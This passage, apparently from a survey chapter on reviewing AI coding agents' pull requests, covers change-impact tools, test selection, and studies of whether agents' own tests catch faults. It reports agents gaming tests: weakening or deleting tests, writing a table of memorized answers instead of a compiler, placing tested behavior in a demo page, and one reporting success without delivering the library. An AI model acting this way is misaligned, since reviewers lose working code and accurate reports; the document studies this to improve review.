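*CHANGEVIZ*, by Gasparini, Fregnan and colleagues, presents a tool that works at the finer level of individual Java methods. It adds a sidebar to each side of a GitHub diff. The left one lists the places in the project that call a method shown in the diff, and the right one lists the definitions of methods that the diff calls. Clicking an entry opens its file at the relevant line. The tool shows only direct callers, since earlier research suggested that following several levels of calls at once is too demanding. It also ignores calls in the old version, to avoid cluttering the screen. As a result, if a patch removes a call to a function that checks permissions, the right sidebar doesn't show that function's definition for the removed call.

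Gasparini (2019), in *Visualisation of Code Changes for Code Review*, tested ChangeViz on two pull requests to JabRef, a Java program for managing references. Half the participants used ChangeViz and half used GitHub. The first pull request had a defect inside the diff, and everyone found it, in similar times. The second had a defect outside it: a change to a method called `build()` had side effects on callers that had nothing to do with the purpose of the pull request. Participants had 25 minutes, with a hint after 15 to think about the side effects of that file's changes. Two of the six people with ChangeViz found the defect, and none of the six with GitHub did. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.45). (The thesis says that ten people took part, but its table of results adds up to twelve.)

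The other four participants missed the defect, although a sidebar beside the diff showed the callers of `build()`. Most of them made little use of the sidebar, even after the hint. When Gasparini explained the defect, they said it was reasonably easy to spot with the tool. Gasparini suspects that the unfamiliar display overwhelmed them, since they had only five minutes to learn it. The two who succeeded were professional developers with more than five years of Java experience. One participant suggested listing callers in test code separately, which would be an easy way to shorten the list, because the test suite should already reveal any problems there.

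*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) rearranges a pull request's diff by call relationships, so that a reviewer reads a changed function followed by the changed functions it calls, whichever files they are in. In 7,490 pull requests to popular Python projects, the median share of changed functions with a call link to another changed function was 30%, and in about 40% of the pull requests the share was at least half. Seven developers who tried the interface on unfamiliar code found it easier to get an overview and move around than on GitHub, though some lost track of functions that appeared in several groups. The study did not measure how many defects they found. CG-Diff leaves out unchanged code, so it helps a reviewer understand a large patch but does not show what else the patch affects.

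Göçmen, Cezayir and Tüzün (2025) also apply the analysis to pull requests in *Enhanced code reviews using pull request based change impact analysis*. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Göçmen and her co-authors stress that conventional review platforms do not visualize the impact of a change. A student project at Bilkent University does this by building a call graph and drawing the functions that a pull request may affect. It also posts comments with a risk score for the whole pull request. The project's website advertises drastic time savings but gives no measurements. A reviewer also learns less from a single score than from the list of functions behind it, which at least identifies the code to check.

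Kamalı and colleagues propose a future system in which an AI agent would write an impact report for each pull request and classify each effect as behavioral, operational or a change to an interface. In their example, the agent would rate a small edit to a default timeout as high impact because many modules depend on it. This would address a weakness of plain impact sets, which do not separate a reworded message from a changed payment, but a language model's classification can be wrong in ways that a graph search cannot.

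### Selecting tests, and finding affected code without any

The most established use of an impact set is to select tests automatically. A test is a function that calls other functions, so the impact set of a patch includes the tests that may behave differently because of it. CI can run those and skip the rest. Chianti, a Java tool by Ryder and colleagues that Gasparini describes, also traces tests back to changes. It splits a patch into small separate changes and links each one to the tests it may affect. If a test fails, the developer needs to look only at the changes linked to it, which helps a lot when a patch contains dozens.

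Suppose the shop has one test each for `discount`, `amount_due`, `quote` and its address labels. Impact analysis selects the tests for `discount` and `amount_due`. It correctly skips the address label test, but it also wrongly skips the `quote` test because it missed the link through the settings file.

Recall matters more than precision in test selection, because a false alarm uses only a little computer time while a miss can let a regression into the program. In human review, each false alarm takes up the reader's attention, and after enough of them the reader may ignore the list of possibly affected code. Hanam and colleagues also note that test selection may tolerate noise that people do not. A tool that serves both purposes should therefore use a cautious impact set to choose tests and show a shorter, more precise one beside the diff.

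Selecting tests by impact is at least better founded than SWE-bench's selection by file, which let through the patch that broke the decoding of Django's session data. If the test that exposed this fault encodes a value before decoding it, a call graph links the changed function to the test. If the test instead decodes stored data that was encoded earlier, the graph has no such link, and only running the full suite would catch the failure.

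An impact set can also show where tests are missing. The tool removes from the set every function that the tests run. In the shop, this leaves `bill` and `ask_manager`. Changed-line coverage ignores unchanged functions such as `bill`, where a customer would first notice the lost discount.

A reviewer who sees `bill` on such a list can ask for a test, or run the function on both versions with an order of 100 euros. A minute's checking will show that `ask_manager` is a false alarm. `quote` is more worrying because it appears on neither list and has a test that CI did not run. To catch such cases, a project that selects tests by impact still needs to run its whole suite from time to time, preferably before each release.

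## When the agent writes the tests

However a project selects its tests, they help only if they expect the right results. In an agent's pull request, the tests closest to the change often come from the agent that wrote the code. Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for every delivery, and someone asks for free delivery on orders over 50 euros. The agent takes "over 50" to include 50 and writes this:

```python
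def delivery_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_delivery_fee():
    assert delivery_fee(50) == 0
    assert delivery_fee(20) == 5
```

An order of exactly 50 euros should still cost 5 euros to deliver, so the function is wrong. The first assertion has the same error, so the test passes.

Like the `'true'` test of the faulty Django guard, this is a fail-to-pass test that runs every line. It even kills the mutant that replaces `>=` with `>`, although that mutant is the correct program. Comparing the old and new versions could reveal that they treat the 50-euro order differently, but a reviewer can tell only from the request that the difference is unwanted.

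### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several people write the same program separately and compare the outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption experimentally in 1986. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) recounts that their programmers worked independently, yet the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

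Knight and Leveson's programmers each worked out separately what the program should do. An agent that tests its own code is in a worse position, because it can base both the code and the test on the same reading of the request.

Sion and April list this shared misreading as one of three reasons to doubt evidence from a program's own author. It can happen without any pressure to pass tests, because the code and the test agree from the start.

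Pressure to pass causes a different problem, already familiar from agents that revise a patch until CI turns green: the code can satisfy the tests that the agent sees without satisfying the request. Sion and April measure the damage as an evaluation gap:

evaluation gap = (share of programs that pass the visible tests) − (share that pass hidden tests of the same specification)

If 90% of an agent's programs passed the visible tests and 70% passed the hidden ones, the gap between the two pass rates would be 20 percentage points. Agents sometimes weaken or delete tests, or write code that handles only the inputs the tests contain.

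The remaining problem is incomplete tests, which can occur even when the code is correct. An agent may implement a rule properly but never write a test for it. Somebody could later break the rule without any test failing.

### What the agent's own pass is worth

The earlier formula for the probability that a passing patch is correct can give a rough estimate of the problem's size. All the figures in this part are illustrative. In the starting case, 60% of patches are correct before testing (*p* = 0.6), every correct patch passes (*a* = 1), and 30% of wrong ones also pass (*b* = 0.3), so a passing patch is correct with probability 0.83.

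Tests that share the code's errors raise *b*, the probability that a wrong patch passes. Suppose 60 of every 100 patches are correct and all 60 pass. At *b* = 0.8, 32 of the 40 wrong patches also pass, so the chance that a passing patch is correct is 60/92, or 0.65. At *b* = 1, every wrong patch passes and the chance is 0.6, the same as before the tests were run.

It helps to split *b* into two parts. Let *m* be the share of wrong patches whose tests repeat the error in the code, and let *b*₀ be the chance that any other wrong patch passes. Then:

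*b* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*₀

If *b*₀ is 0.3 and half of all wrong patches come with a matching wrong test, *b* is 0.65 and a pass brings the chance that the patch is correct to 0.70. Writing more tests from the same reading of the request lowers *b*₀ but does not change *m*. Even if *b*₀ fell to zero, *b* would be 0.5 and the chance would reach only 0.75.

CI normally also runs the project's older tests. These were written before the patch, so they can't be based on the agent's misreading of the task. But they often don't cover the new behavior, as Dipongkor and colleagues' coverage figures for Python showed.

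### An experiment with faulty code in view

In *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how a model's faulty code affects the tests it writes next. They used three collections of programming tasks, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, in which each task has a description, a correct reference solution and a set of tests.

Five language models wrote ten solutions to each task. The researchers kept solutions that ran, gave a wrong output on at least one reference test, and failed no more than half of the tests. If several remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests. The resulting faults were therefore subtle.

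Each model then wrote tests under several conditions. In the simplest, it saw only the task description, in a new conversation. In another, it saw the description and the faulty code together. A third condition imitated an ordinary session with a coding assistant. The conversation opened with the request for code, presented the faulty program as the model's own answer, and ended with a request for tests. The researchers let the models repair tests that did not compile, but not adjust assertions to fit the program.

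A set of tests detected a fault if at least one of them failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests from the imitated session detected about 14%.

| Model | Loss in detection when the prompt also contains the faulty code | Loss in detection when the tests follow the code in one conversation |
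|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 points | 10.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 points | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 points | 7.9 points |

Each loss is relative to tests from the description alone, and all ten are statistically significant. (The last column averages 12.7 points, although the paper's own summary puts the difference at 11.7.)

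Once the models could see the code, they seem to have taken their expected results mainly from it. Giving them the description along with the code improved detection by only 1.9 points on average, and not significantly for any model. Zhao and colleagues saw the same tendency in Java when models worked from buggy code.

Better prompting did not help much. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarize the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their own tests. Tests from all three methods were still 13 to 16 points behind tests written from the description alone. On MBPP, the models wrote better tests even from deliberately vague descriptions than from the full description with the code attached.

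The tests' assertions seem to explain the result, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check them directly. The researchers counted how often a test reached a point where the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs, whichever output the test expected. Tests from the description alone often did this least, yet they detected the most faults. In the delivery example, any test of an order of 50 euros reaches the faulty behavior, but only a test that expects a fee of 5 euros detects it. Differences in coverage and in the number of tests do not explain the result. For every model, tests from the description alone and tests from the imitated session both ran more than 95% of the lines on average, and the prompting method that produced the most tests still did worse.

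If a test suite fails only when it detects the fault, these rates put *b* at roughly 0.86 for tests that follow the code and 0.75 for tests from the description. With *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 1, a pass would raise the chance of correctness to 0.64 and 0.67, respectively. Both chances are probably too low for agents in general, because the experiment kept only hard faults. But they show that hiding the code from the model by itself helps only modestly. Three quarters of the faults escaped tests that the same model wrote without seeing the code. The experiment does not show whether the model misread those tasks again or just did not try the right input.

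The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks are short and self-contained. An agent in a real project can read documentation and older tests, which may correct a misreading. This experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for the strongest agents.

### When agents write their tests

Agents often write tests after the code, the order that Konstantinou and colleagues tested. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) reconstructed how GitHub's Copilot command-line agent built its successful patches for SWE-bench Verified with 18 models. In 52% of the patches that included test changes, the agent wrote all of those tests after its last necessary edit to the code. In 17%, it wrote at least one test before that edit. In the rest, it wrote the tests and made that edit in the same step.

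Only 8.7% of the patches had a recorded run in which a test failed before the fix and passed after it. A reviewer who sees a new regression test in one of the patches usually has no evidence from the agent's session that the test ever failed.

Models differ widely in how often they write the test first. GPT-6 Astra wrote a test before the fix in 63% of its patches with test changes, and 38% showed the test failing and then passing. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 8% and 0.5%, although it solved slightly more of the benchmark's tasks. Writing the test first prevents the finished code from biasing it, but the test may still not reflect an independent reading of the request, because the agent may already have a solution in mind.

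### How often agents add tests, and what happens to the old ones

Agents' pull requests now include tests fairly often. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Most of the rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which submitted over two thirds of the July pull requests and added or modified tests in 58% of them. The share for Devin, Cognition's agent, stayed near a third throughout.

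Among pull requests with tests, 59% of Devin's and 4% of Codex's included a later change to a test file that was already in the first submission. Haque and colleagues could not tell whether the agent or a person made these changes. They also identified test files by name without examining the contents, so a new test and a corrected import line count the same.

Whether agents change tests more often than humans can depend on whether the comparison accounts for the project and the size of the change. *Testing with Coding Agents* covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects, and about 60% of both the agent-supported and the human ones changed test code. But within a single project and for changes of equal size, the odds that an agent-supported pull request changed tests were 1.65 times as high. In a project where 60% of human pull requests change tests, that would mean about 71%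 of agent-supported ones do. The overall rates were probably similar because agents were more active in projects that test less.

Agents were more likely than humans to add tests but less likely to modify or delete existing ones. The odds ratios, agent to human, were about 1.5 for adding, 0.70 to 0.76 for modifying and 0.51 to 0.77 for deleting. Adding a test is largely self-contained work, but changing an old one requires understanding what it was for.

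An old test that still passes but no longer checks the behavior that matters is harder to notice than a failing one. Before the delivery change, a test of a 20-euro order covered the only rule. It still passes after the change, but it doesn't check the new threshold. The Java study cites a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests like this, because the agents respond to failures and these tests don't fail.

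### Assertions, flakiness and mocks

A test without an assertion can fail only if the program crashes. In the Java projects, tests added in agent-supported pull requests were more likely than those in human pull requests to contain an assertion or another explicit check, with odds 1.71 times as high. This is mildly reassuring, although it does not show that the checks test for the correct behavior.

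In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how demanding the assertions are in Python tests. They counted an assertion as strong if it checks a specific value or error, and as weak if it checks only, for instance, that a result exists. About 88% of human assertions were strong, against 85% of the agents'. This comparison is close to worthless, as they largely concede. Their program did not recognize the plain `assert` statement used with pytest, a popular Python test runner. It found assertions in only 7% of the human test files and 16% of the agents'.

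Their count of unusual inputs is more informative. Agents' tests used zero as an input more than twice as often as human tests (27.7% against 11.2%), and they tried null values and empty collections more often too. The program counted only values written directly into a call, so it may have missed inputs that people stored in variables first. An unusual input helps only if the test expects the right result for it. In the delivery example, the agent tested the boundary but expected the wrong result.

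To assess flakiness, the same study counted code that often makes tests unreliable, such as random numbers, fixed waits and file access. It found 0.41 instances per agent test file and 0.30 per human test file. The plan was to run a sample of the suspicious tests 100 times each, but the paper reports only the counts. A test that opens a file may be stable, so the difference is a reason to rerun agents' tests a few times, but it is far from proof that more of them are flaky.

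Mocks deserve more attention from reviewers. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a payment service, that a test can use without moving any money. Whoever writes the test decides what the mock returns. Suppose that a bank's real service answers a refused payment with the text `"declined"`, and an agent assumes that it answers `False`:

```python
def pay(bank, amount):
    if bank.authorize(amount):
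        return "paid"
    return "refused"

def test_refused_payment():
    bank = Mock()
    bank.authorize.return_value = False
    assert pay(bank, 30) == "refused"
```

The test passes because the code and the mock contain the same mistaken assumption about the bank. In production, `"declined"` is a nonempty string, which Python counts as true, so the shop treats the refused payment as paid. Rerunning the test in the project's CI won't expose the mistake because the test never contacts the bank.

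Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, tested how well models write mocks. They took 165 sets of tests from Java and Python projects, removed the parts that create and check mocks, and had six language models and three coding agents fill them in. The agents' tests ran far more often than those of the models working alone, especially in Java. But the agents' mocks did not match the reference behavior any better, and their tests were no better at catching code that used a component wrongly. Being able to run a test and fix its errors evidently helps an agent get the test working, but a mock with the wrong return value raises no error for the agent to correct.

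Ning and colleagues also cite a study of 1.2 million GitHub commits in which agents added mocks more often than human developers, and increasingly so. Mocks are useful when real components are slow or unavailable. But a reviewer should check a mock's return values against the real component's documentation, because a passing test cannot confirm them.

### A matched comparison of the evidence in pull requests

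A pull request can offer evidence other than tests. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) asked whether the evidence fits the change. They expected agents to leave more of their work unverified than people do. To test this, they matched 1,454 agent pull requests one to one with human pull requests from the same projects, submitted within 90 days and as close in size as possible.

The VeeReview tool looks for evidence at four levels. For example, it looks for some sign that the result met a stated requirement, and for a unit test, which tests a small piece of code by itself, when logic has changed. A language model judges the first three levels in the table. For the last, a fixed rule checks which files the pull request changed and whether a related test exists.

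| What changed, and what should check it | Agents: no check found | Humans: no check found | Tool's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, acceptance evidence | 64.8% | 74.0% | 4% |
| System behavior, system test | 56.8% | 70.1% | 32% |
| Interface, integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% | 60% |
| Program logic, unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% | 44% |

Agents did better at every level, contrary to the prediction, although the difference for interfaces was not statistically significant. The last column shows why this is weak evidence. Dautovi and Wu had decided in advance that the tool should agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, and it never did. The two human labelers also barely agreed with each other, so their labels cannot establish how accurate the tool is. When Dautovi and Wu ran the tool again on the same pull requests, about a quarter of its judgments changed.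 They therefore report the differences as observations made with this tool and do not claim that agents verify their work better.

Some simpler counts are less doubtful. Agents' pull requests changed test files more often (32.5% against 23.7%) and linked to an issue more often (29.7% against 11.6%). Adjusting for these two habits and for size removed 34% to 60% of the agents' advantage at the levels the language model judged. At the level decided by the fixed rule, no clear difference remained. Dautovi and Wu suspect that the language model was partly responding to how well pull requests were presented, and agents tend to write tidy descriptions with links.

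Even if VeeReview were accurate, it would help little with shared errors. It determines whether a check is present but not where the expected answer came from, so the delivery test would count as full evidence for its change.

### How many planted bugs agents' tests catch

The strongest evidence in favor of agents' tests comes from a November 2026 study by Goel and colleagues. They planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had written for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then measured how many each set of tests caught. The tests that the agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests in the same files. The benchmark's own tests, which the agents had not seen, caught 77.1%.

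The agents' tests did much better than the projects' existing tests and came fairly close to the benchmark's tests, which come from human developers. They also found 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total. A maintainer who deletes an agent's tests on principle would lose useful protection.

Goel and colleagues studied only patches that had already solved their tasks, so their result is consistent with the argument about shared misreadings. A patch that misread the request would usually have failed the benchmark's tests and dropped out of the sample. The 68% therefore measures how well agents' tests catch bugs planted in correct code. In the split formula, it is evidence about *b*₀, the chance that a wrong patch passes when the tests do not repeat its error, but not about *m*. The 32% miss rate is close to the illustrative 0.3, though real mistakes may be harder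 to catch than planted ones.

Sion and April's own experiment has the same limit. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs and tests for three small services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Each service had a written specification and hidden tests, and the agent built each one five times. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so the evaluation gap was zero and the researchers had no misreadings to study. They then ran the agent's tests on faulty variants of a correct program, with 46 planted faults in all, and the tests caught 85.1% of them on average.

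The faults that the agent's tests missed followed a pattern. In the payment service, a client can attach a label to a request so that resending it does not charge the customer again. The specification ties the label to the user, and the agent's code did this correctly every time. But the agent never tested whether this still worked when the same user logged in again and resent the request, so a planted fault that tied the label to the login session passed all of the agent's tests in all five runs.

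The same model did better in a new conversation that started from the specification, without the original agent's code or tests. After it had also read the code and added more tests, its tests caught 95.4% of the faults. The two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, so the gain came from a minority of them. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught 85.1% under the same arrangement, no more than the original agent. Because this comparison involved only one pair of models, it cannot separate the effect of using another company's model from the effect of using a less suitable one. It also could not show the main benefit one might hope for from a different model, which is that it would misread different requests from those the original model misreads.

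Agents' tests also miss more bugs in code that doesn't affect the benchmark's results. Goel and colleagues undid each block of code in the agents' patches, one at a time, and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, about 11% of the blocks could be undone without changing the result, although most of these did change how the program behaves. Agents' tests caught 31.2% of the bugs planted in these blocks, compared with 73.2% of those planted in the rest. A reviewer who finds an edit that the request does not explain should not assume that the agent's tests cover it, even when they cover the rest of the patch well.

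## Checks that the agent does not control

A reviewer who distrusts an agent's tests can change who runs them, who sets the expected results, or whether the agent sees them. Each change removes a different source of error, but all have drawbacks, and some make the tests worse in other ways.

### Rerunning the agent's tests

The check that takes the least effort is to copy the patch to a clean machine and run its tests again, so that reviewers can see the results directly instead of relying on the agent's account. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 programs for engineering calculations that agents had submitted as finished and that then failed an independent evaluation. In 15 of them (6.0%), the agent had changed the program after its last test run. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, edited a formula after its tests had passed, and the program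 then gave a negative value for accumulated plastic strain, a measure of permanent deformation. Rerunning the tests on the submitted code could expose mistakes like this one.

In 71 of the programs (28.5%), however, the agent's checks shared an error with the code. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results, so its tests would pass on any machine. The most common weakness, in 182 programs, was that the tests left out relevant cases, and a rerun does not help with that either. (Language models assigned these labels, and a program could have several.)

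Reruns can also raise false alarms. In the experiment by Sion and April, the software that ran the tests called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed one crashed, even on a correct program. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had first counted as invalid. One coding agent that received these crashes as bug reports replied that the tests had been called incorrectly and left its code unchanged. Running the same test on the old version helps identify such false alarms, because an identical crash on both versions often suggests a problem with the test or the machine.

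### What failing on the old version shows

A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) expects an agent's test to fail when someone undoes the source edits. Google has automated this rule in Passerine, its agent for repairing bugs reported inside the company. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system extracts the new test from the agent's patch, runs it on the old version of the code and rejects the patch if the test passes. Google's code owners strongly prefer a bug fix to come with a fail-to-pass test.

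But the rule compares only the old version with the agent's version, and a wrong patch can differ from the old version just as a right one does. Take the shop that charged 5 euros for every delivery, and the agent that made delivery free from 50 euros when the request said over 50:

| Assertion | Old version | Agent's version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delivery_fee(60) == 0` | fails | passes | passes |
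| `delivery_fee(50) == 0` | fails | passes | fails |
| `delivery_fee(50) == 5` | passes | fails | passes |

A reviewer of a new pull request has no correct version to run, so the assertions about 60 euros and about free delivery at 50 look equally good. The last assertion would expose the mistake, but a filter that keeps only fail-to-pass tests would discard it, because the old version also charged 5 euros for that order. The filter would keep a single test that makes both the 60-euro assertion and the last one, because that test fails on the old version, and the test would expose the mistake by also failing on the agent's version.

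*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) calls such a test rigorous. A lax test accepts the correct program but also some wrong ones, as the 60-euro assertion does on its own. A misaligned test rejects the correct program. The paper's real example is a bug in the algebra library SymPy. When printing a formula, SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators, which changed the formula's meaning. A test that asserts only that the output differs from the known wrong text is lax, because it accepts a patch that simplifies the formula before printing and leaves the faulty code unchanged.

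The researchers gave tests written from issue descriptions to a repair agent running GPT-5 mini. They had a model produce faulty variants of the accepted fix and counted how often a variant passed a test but failed the project's own test. They classed tests with counts above the median as lax and those below it as rigorous. Rigorous tests raised the share of issues the agent fixed from 67.3% to 75.8%. Lax tests made no difference (69.5% with and without them), even though they all failed on the old version and passed on the accepted fix. Misaligned tests reduced the rate from 44.5% to 40.9%.

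In the same paper, when one agent wrote both the fix and the test, both were wrong in 19.9% of tasks, 1.87 times the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. The agent's test was also wrong in 86 of the 166 tasks with a wrong fix. Those 86 include every test that repeated the code's mistake, because such a test must reject the accepted fix. The share of this agent's wrong patches whose tests repeat the error (*m* in the split formula) was therefore at most about 0.52. In the other 80 tasks, the test was correct but too weak to catch the wrong fix, and the agent stopped once that fix passed.

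A test can also fail on the old version for a reason unrelated to the request, such as a missing import. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example from Django, where an automatically generated test failed on the old version and passed on the new one without reproducing the reported problem with sliced queries. The log of the failing run is therefore worth reading. If the test fails with "expected 0, got 5" for a 60-euro order, that is good evidence that it checks the requested behavior.

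### Tests written from the request alone

To avoid shared errors, a project can have tests written by a generator that never sees the patch. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, built such a generator at IBM, called e-Otter++. It receives only the issue description and the old version, and works in four steps:

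1. A language model finds the relevant code and writes a candidate test.
2. The system runs the test on the old version, and a model judges from the log whether it fails for the reason in the issue. If not, the system retrieves more code and rewrites the test, up to ten times.
3. It repeats the process with reworded versions of the issue and different selections of code, to get a varied set of tests.
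4. It picks one test, partly by running the candidates on patches that another system has generated as stand-ins for the missing fix.

On 449 issues, 63% of the chosen tests failed on the old version and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 37% for the best earlier system with a published description. More than a third of the tests were still unusable, and nobody knows which tests are unusable when reviewing a new pull request.

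Google found a much larger gap between failing tests and correct ones. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes an agent that wrote tests for 80 internal bugs, with 20 attempts at each. It produced a test that failed on the old version for 85% of the bugs, but one that also passed on the true fix for only 28%.

Imperfect tests can still be useful in bulk. When a repair system had generated many patches for a bug, Google ranked them by the share of generated tests they passed, and the top patch was correct in 70% of cases. The tests also helped guide repair. Of the 23 bugs with a valid test, the system fixed 17 with the test and 13 without it. This result is an upper bound because the researchers used the true fix to decide which tests were valid.

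Part of the difficulty is that issue descriptions are often ambiguous and rarely explain how to run the project's tests (*Echo*, 2026). Hiding the patch also removes information such as the names of new functions and the arguments they take. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent that wrote the fix and the test together produced a valid test for 72.3% of issues, 11.8 percentage points more than the same agent writing only the test. In a study of 120 Google bugs, Cheng and colleagues likewise found that an agent doing both jobs produced valid tests for at least as many bugs as a dedicated test agent.

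These results seem to conflict with those of Konstantinou and colleagues, whose models caught more faults when they had not seen the faulty code. But the studies measured different things. A valid test accepts the correct program, whereas catching a fault means rejecting one particular wrong program. Code in view helps a model write a test that runs properly, and also tempts it to copy the code's mistakes into the expected results. A sensible compromise is to show the generator the names and arguments of the functions and hide their contents. (In the experiments on short tasks, the models needed little more than that to write a working test.)

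### Tests held back from the agent

Agents can optimize their code for tests that they can run repeatedly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) had agents write 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a user would. For a database, a visible test might check grouping rows, and a hidden one might join two tables and then group the result. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed many of the hidden ones, and the gap tended to widen with program size. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorized answers to the visible tests.

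An honest but incomplete program would also show a gap, because combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so the researchers go too far in treating the whole gap as evidence of gaming. *OWE-Bench* (2026) compares an agent's gap with that of a good reference solution on the same tests. In one building-design task, agents had a larger gap than the best-known designs, and about half of the excess was related to the larger buildings in the hidden set. A gap matters to a reviewer whatever its cause. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible check failed hidden ones.

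An agent can still aim at tests when only their source code is hidden. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two Copilot agents at Microsoft to rebuild an existing table component as a reusable library for another web framework. They scored the results with 222 tests of the component's behavior. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 12 other runs, an agent could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not how the tests worked. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or all 222.

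The tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of the 12 runs, the agent built some of the tested behavior into the page and left the library's version unused or missing. One agent reported success after delivering a single 1,758-line file with no library. To confirm the problem in another run, Ma and colleagues replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same replacement in a working library made 12 of them fail. This is mutation testing on a larger scale, and reviewers can use it on any patch that is supposed to deliver a particular component. The study covers one task and two agents, so it does not establish how common the behavior is.

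Only the tests of the new behavior need to stay hidden, and hiding a project's older tests would make agents' patches worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that two models did 4 to 5 percentage points better when they could see tests from earlier requests. Those tests protected existing behavior and revealed names and conventions that later work relied on.

Hidden tests also get used up. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a method for building AI agents from written specifications, keeps 30% to 60% of the tests hidden during development. In production, any hidden test that fails becomes visible so that the agent can be corrected, and the test then no longer provides independent evidence. To slow this loss, Sion and April send the coding agent only the input, the observed behavior and the requirement it violates, and withhold the test code.

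### A separate agent for testing

Hamdi and colleagues combined several of these ideas by splitting the work between a coder agent and a tester agent. Both received the task description but kept separate conversations. The tester could run a compiled copy of the program but did not have its source code. It wrote tests, kept them from one version to the next, and sent the coder comments and the names of failing tests. Only the tester could approve the program.

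With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submitted programs were correct, compared with 75 when the roles were reversed. On the stricter measure of three successes in three attempts, the first arrangement scored 88.8% and the second 84.7%. When each model answered once without running any code, Astra scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4%.

Some of that gain probably came from running and revising the code. Claude Opus 5 improved from 65.9% to 77.1% on the same measure when it could test its own work, with no separate tester. Hamdi and colleagues did not run Astra or Fable alone in that way, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of splitting the roles. The tester had approved all 16 wrong programs, and they had passed its tests, so code can still be wrong after a separate tester approves it.

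Sion and April's comparison isolates the effect better, because every set of tests faced the same planted faults. The coding agent's own tests caught 85.1% of them, and tests written in a fresh conversation from the specification alone caught 90.6%. Reading the code and adding more tests increased that to 95.4%. The fresh conversation also raised questions about the specification that the coding agent never did, such as whether case-insensitivity should extend to non-English letters. The extra testing used 67,000 to 126,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per service.

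The larger problem was that correct programs were rejected. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were truly wrong, mostly because they required behavior that the specification left open, but a single wrong test is enough to block a patch. If each test has a 1% chance of being wrong, about half of 70-test suites contain at least one wrong test. Even after Sion and April corrected for the fault in their test software, the most thorough arrangement blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Since every final program was correct, they could not measure how many incorrect ones the arrangement would have stopped.

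### Acceptance tests that people write

Before the agent starts, someone who knows what the shop wants can settle the delivery question by writing down three cases: delivery costs 5 euros for an order of 49 euros, 5 euros for an order of 50, and nothing for an order of 51. These expected results cannot reflect the agent's misreading, and the person who asked for the change can check them without reading any code.

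Sion and April propose a fuller version, in which a person approves a list of what the software must demonstrate before any code is written. For a document service, the list might require that no user's request ever returns another user's document. Their experiment did not include such lists, so the benefit is unmeasured. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build games, also sets its criteria before any game exists, but a separate agent writes them. The tests later run on a copy of the finished game, which they must not alter.

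Tests written by people can also be wrong or too narrow, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed, and they take time from the people whom agents are supposed to relieve. That time is best spent on boundaries, permissions and payments, where a misreading is likely and harmful. Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests also checking that the requested component does the work.

### Six model reviewers and three kinds of evidence

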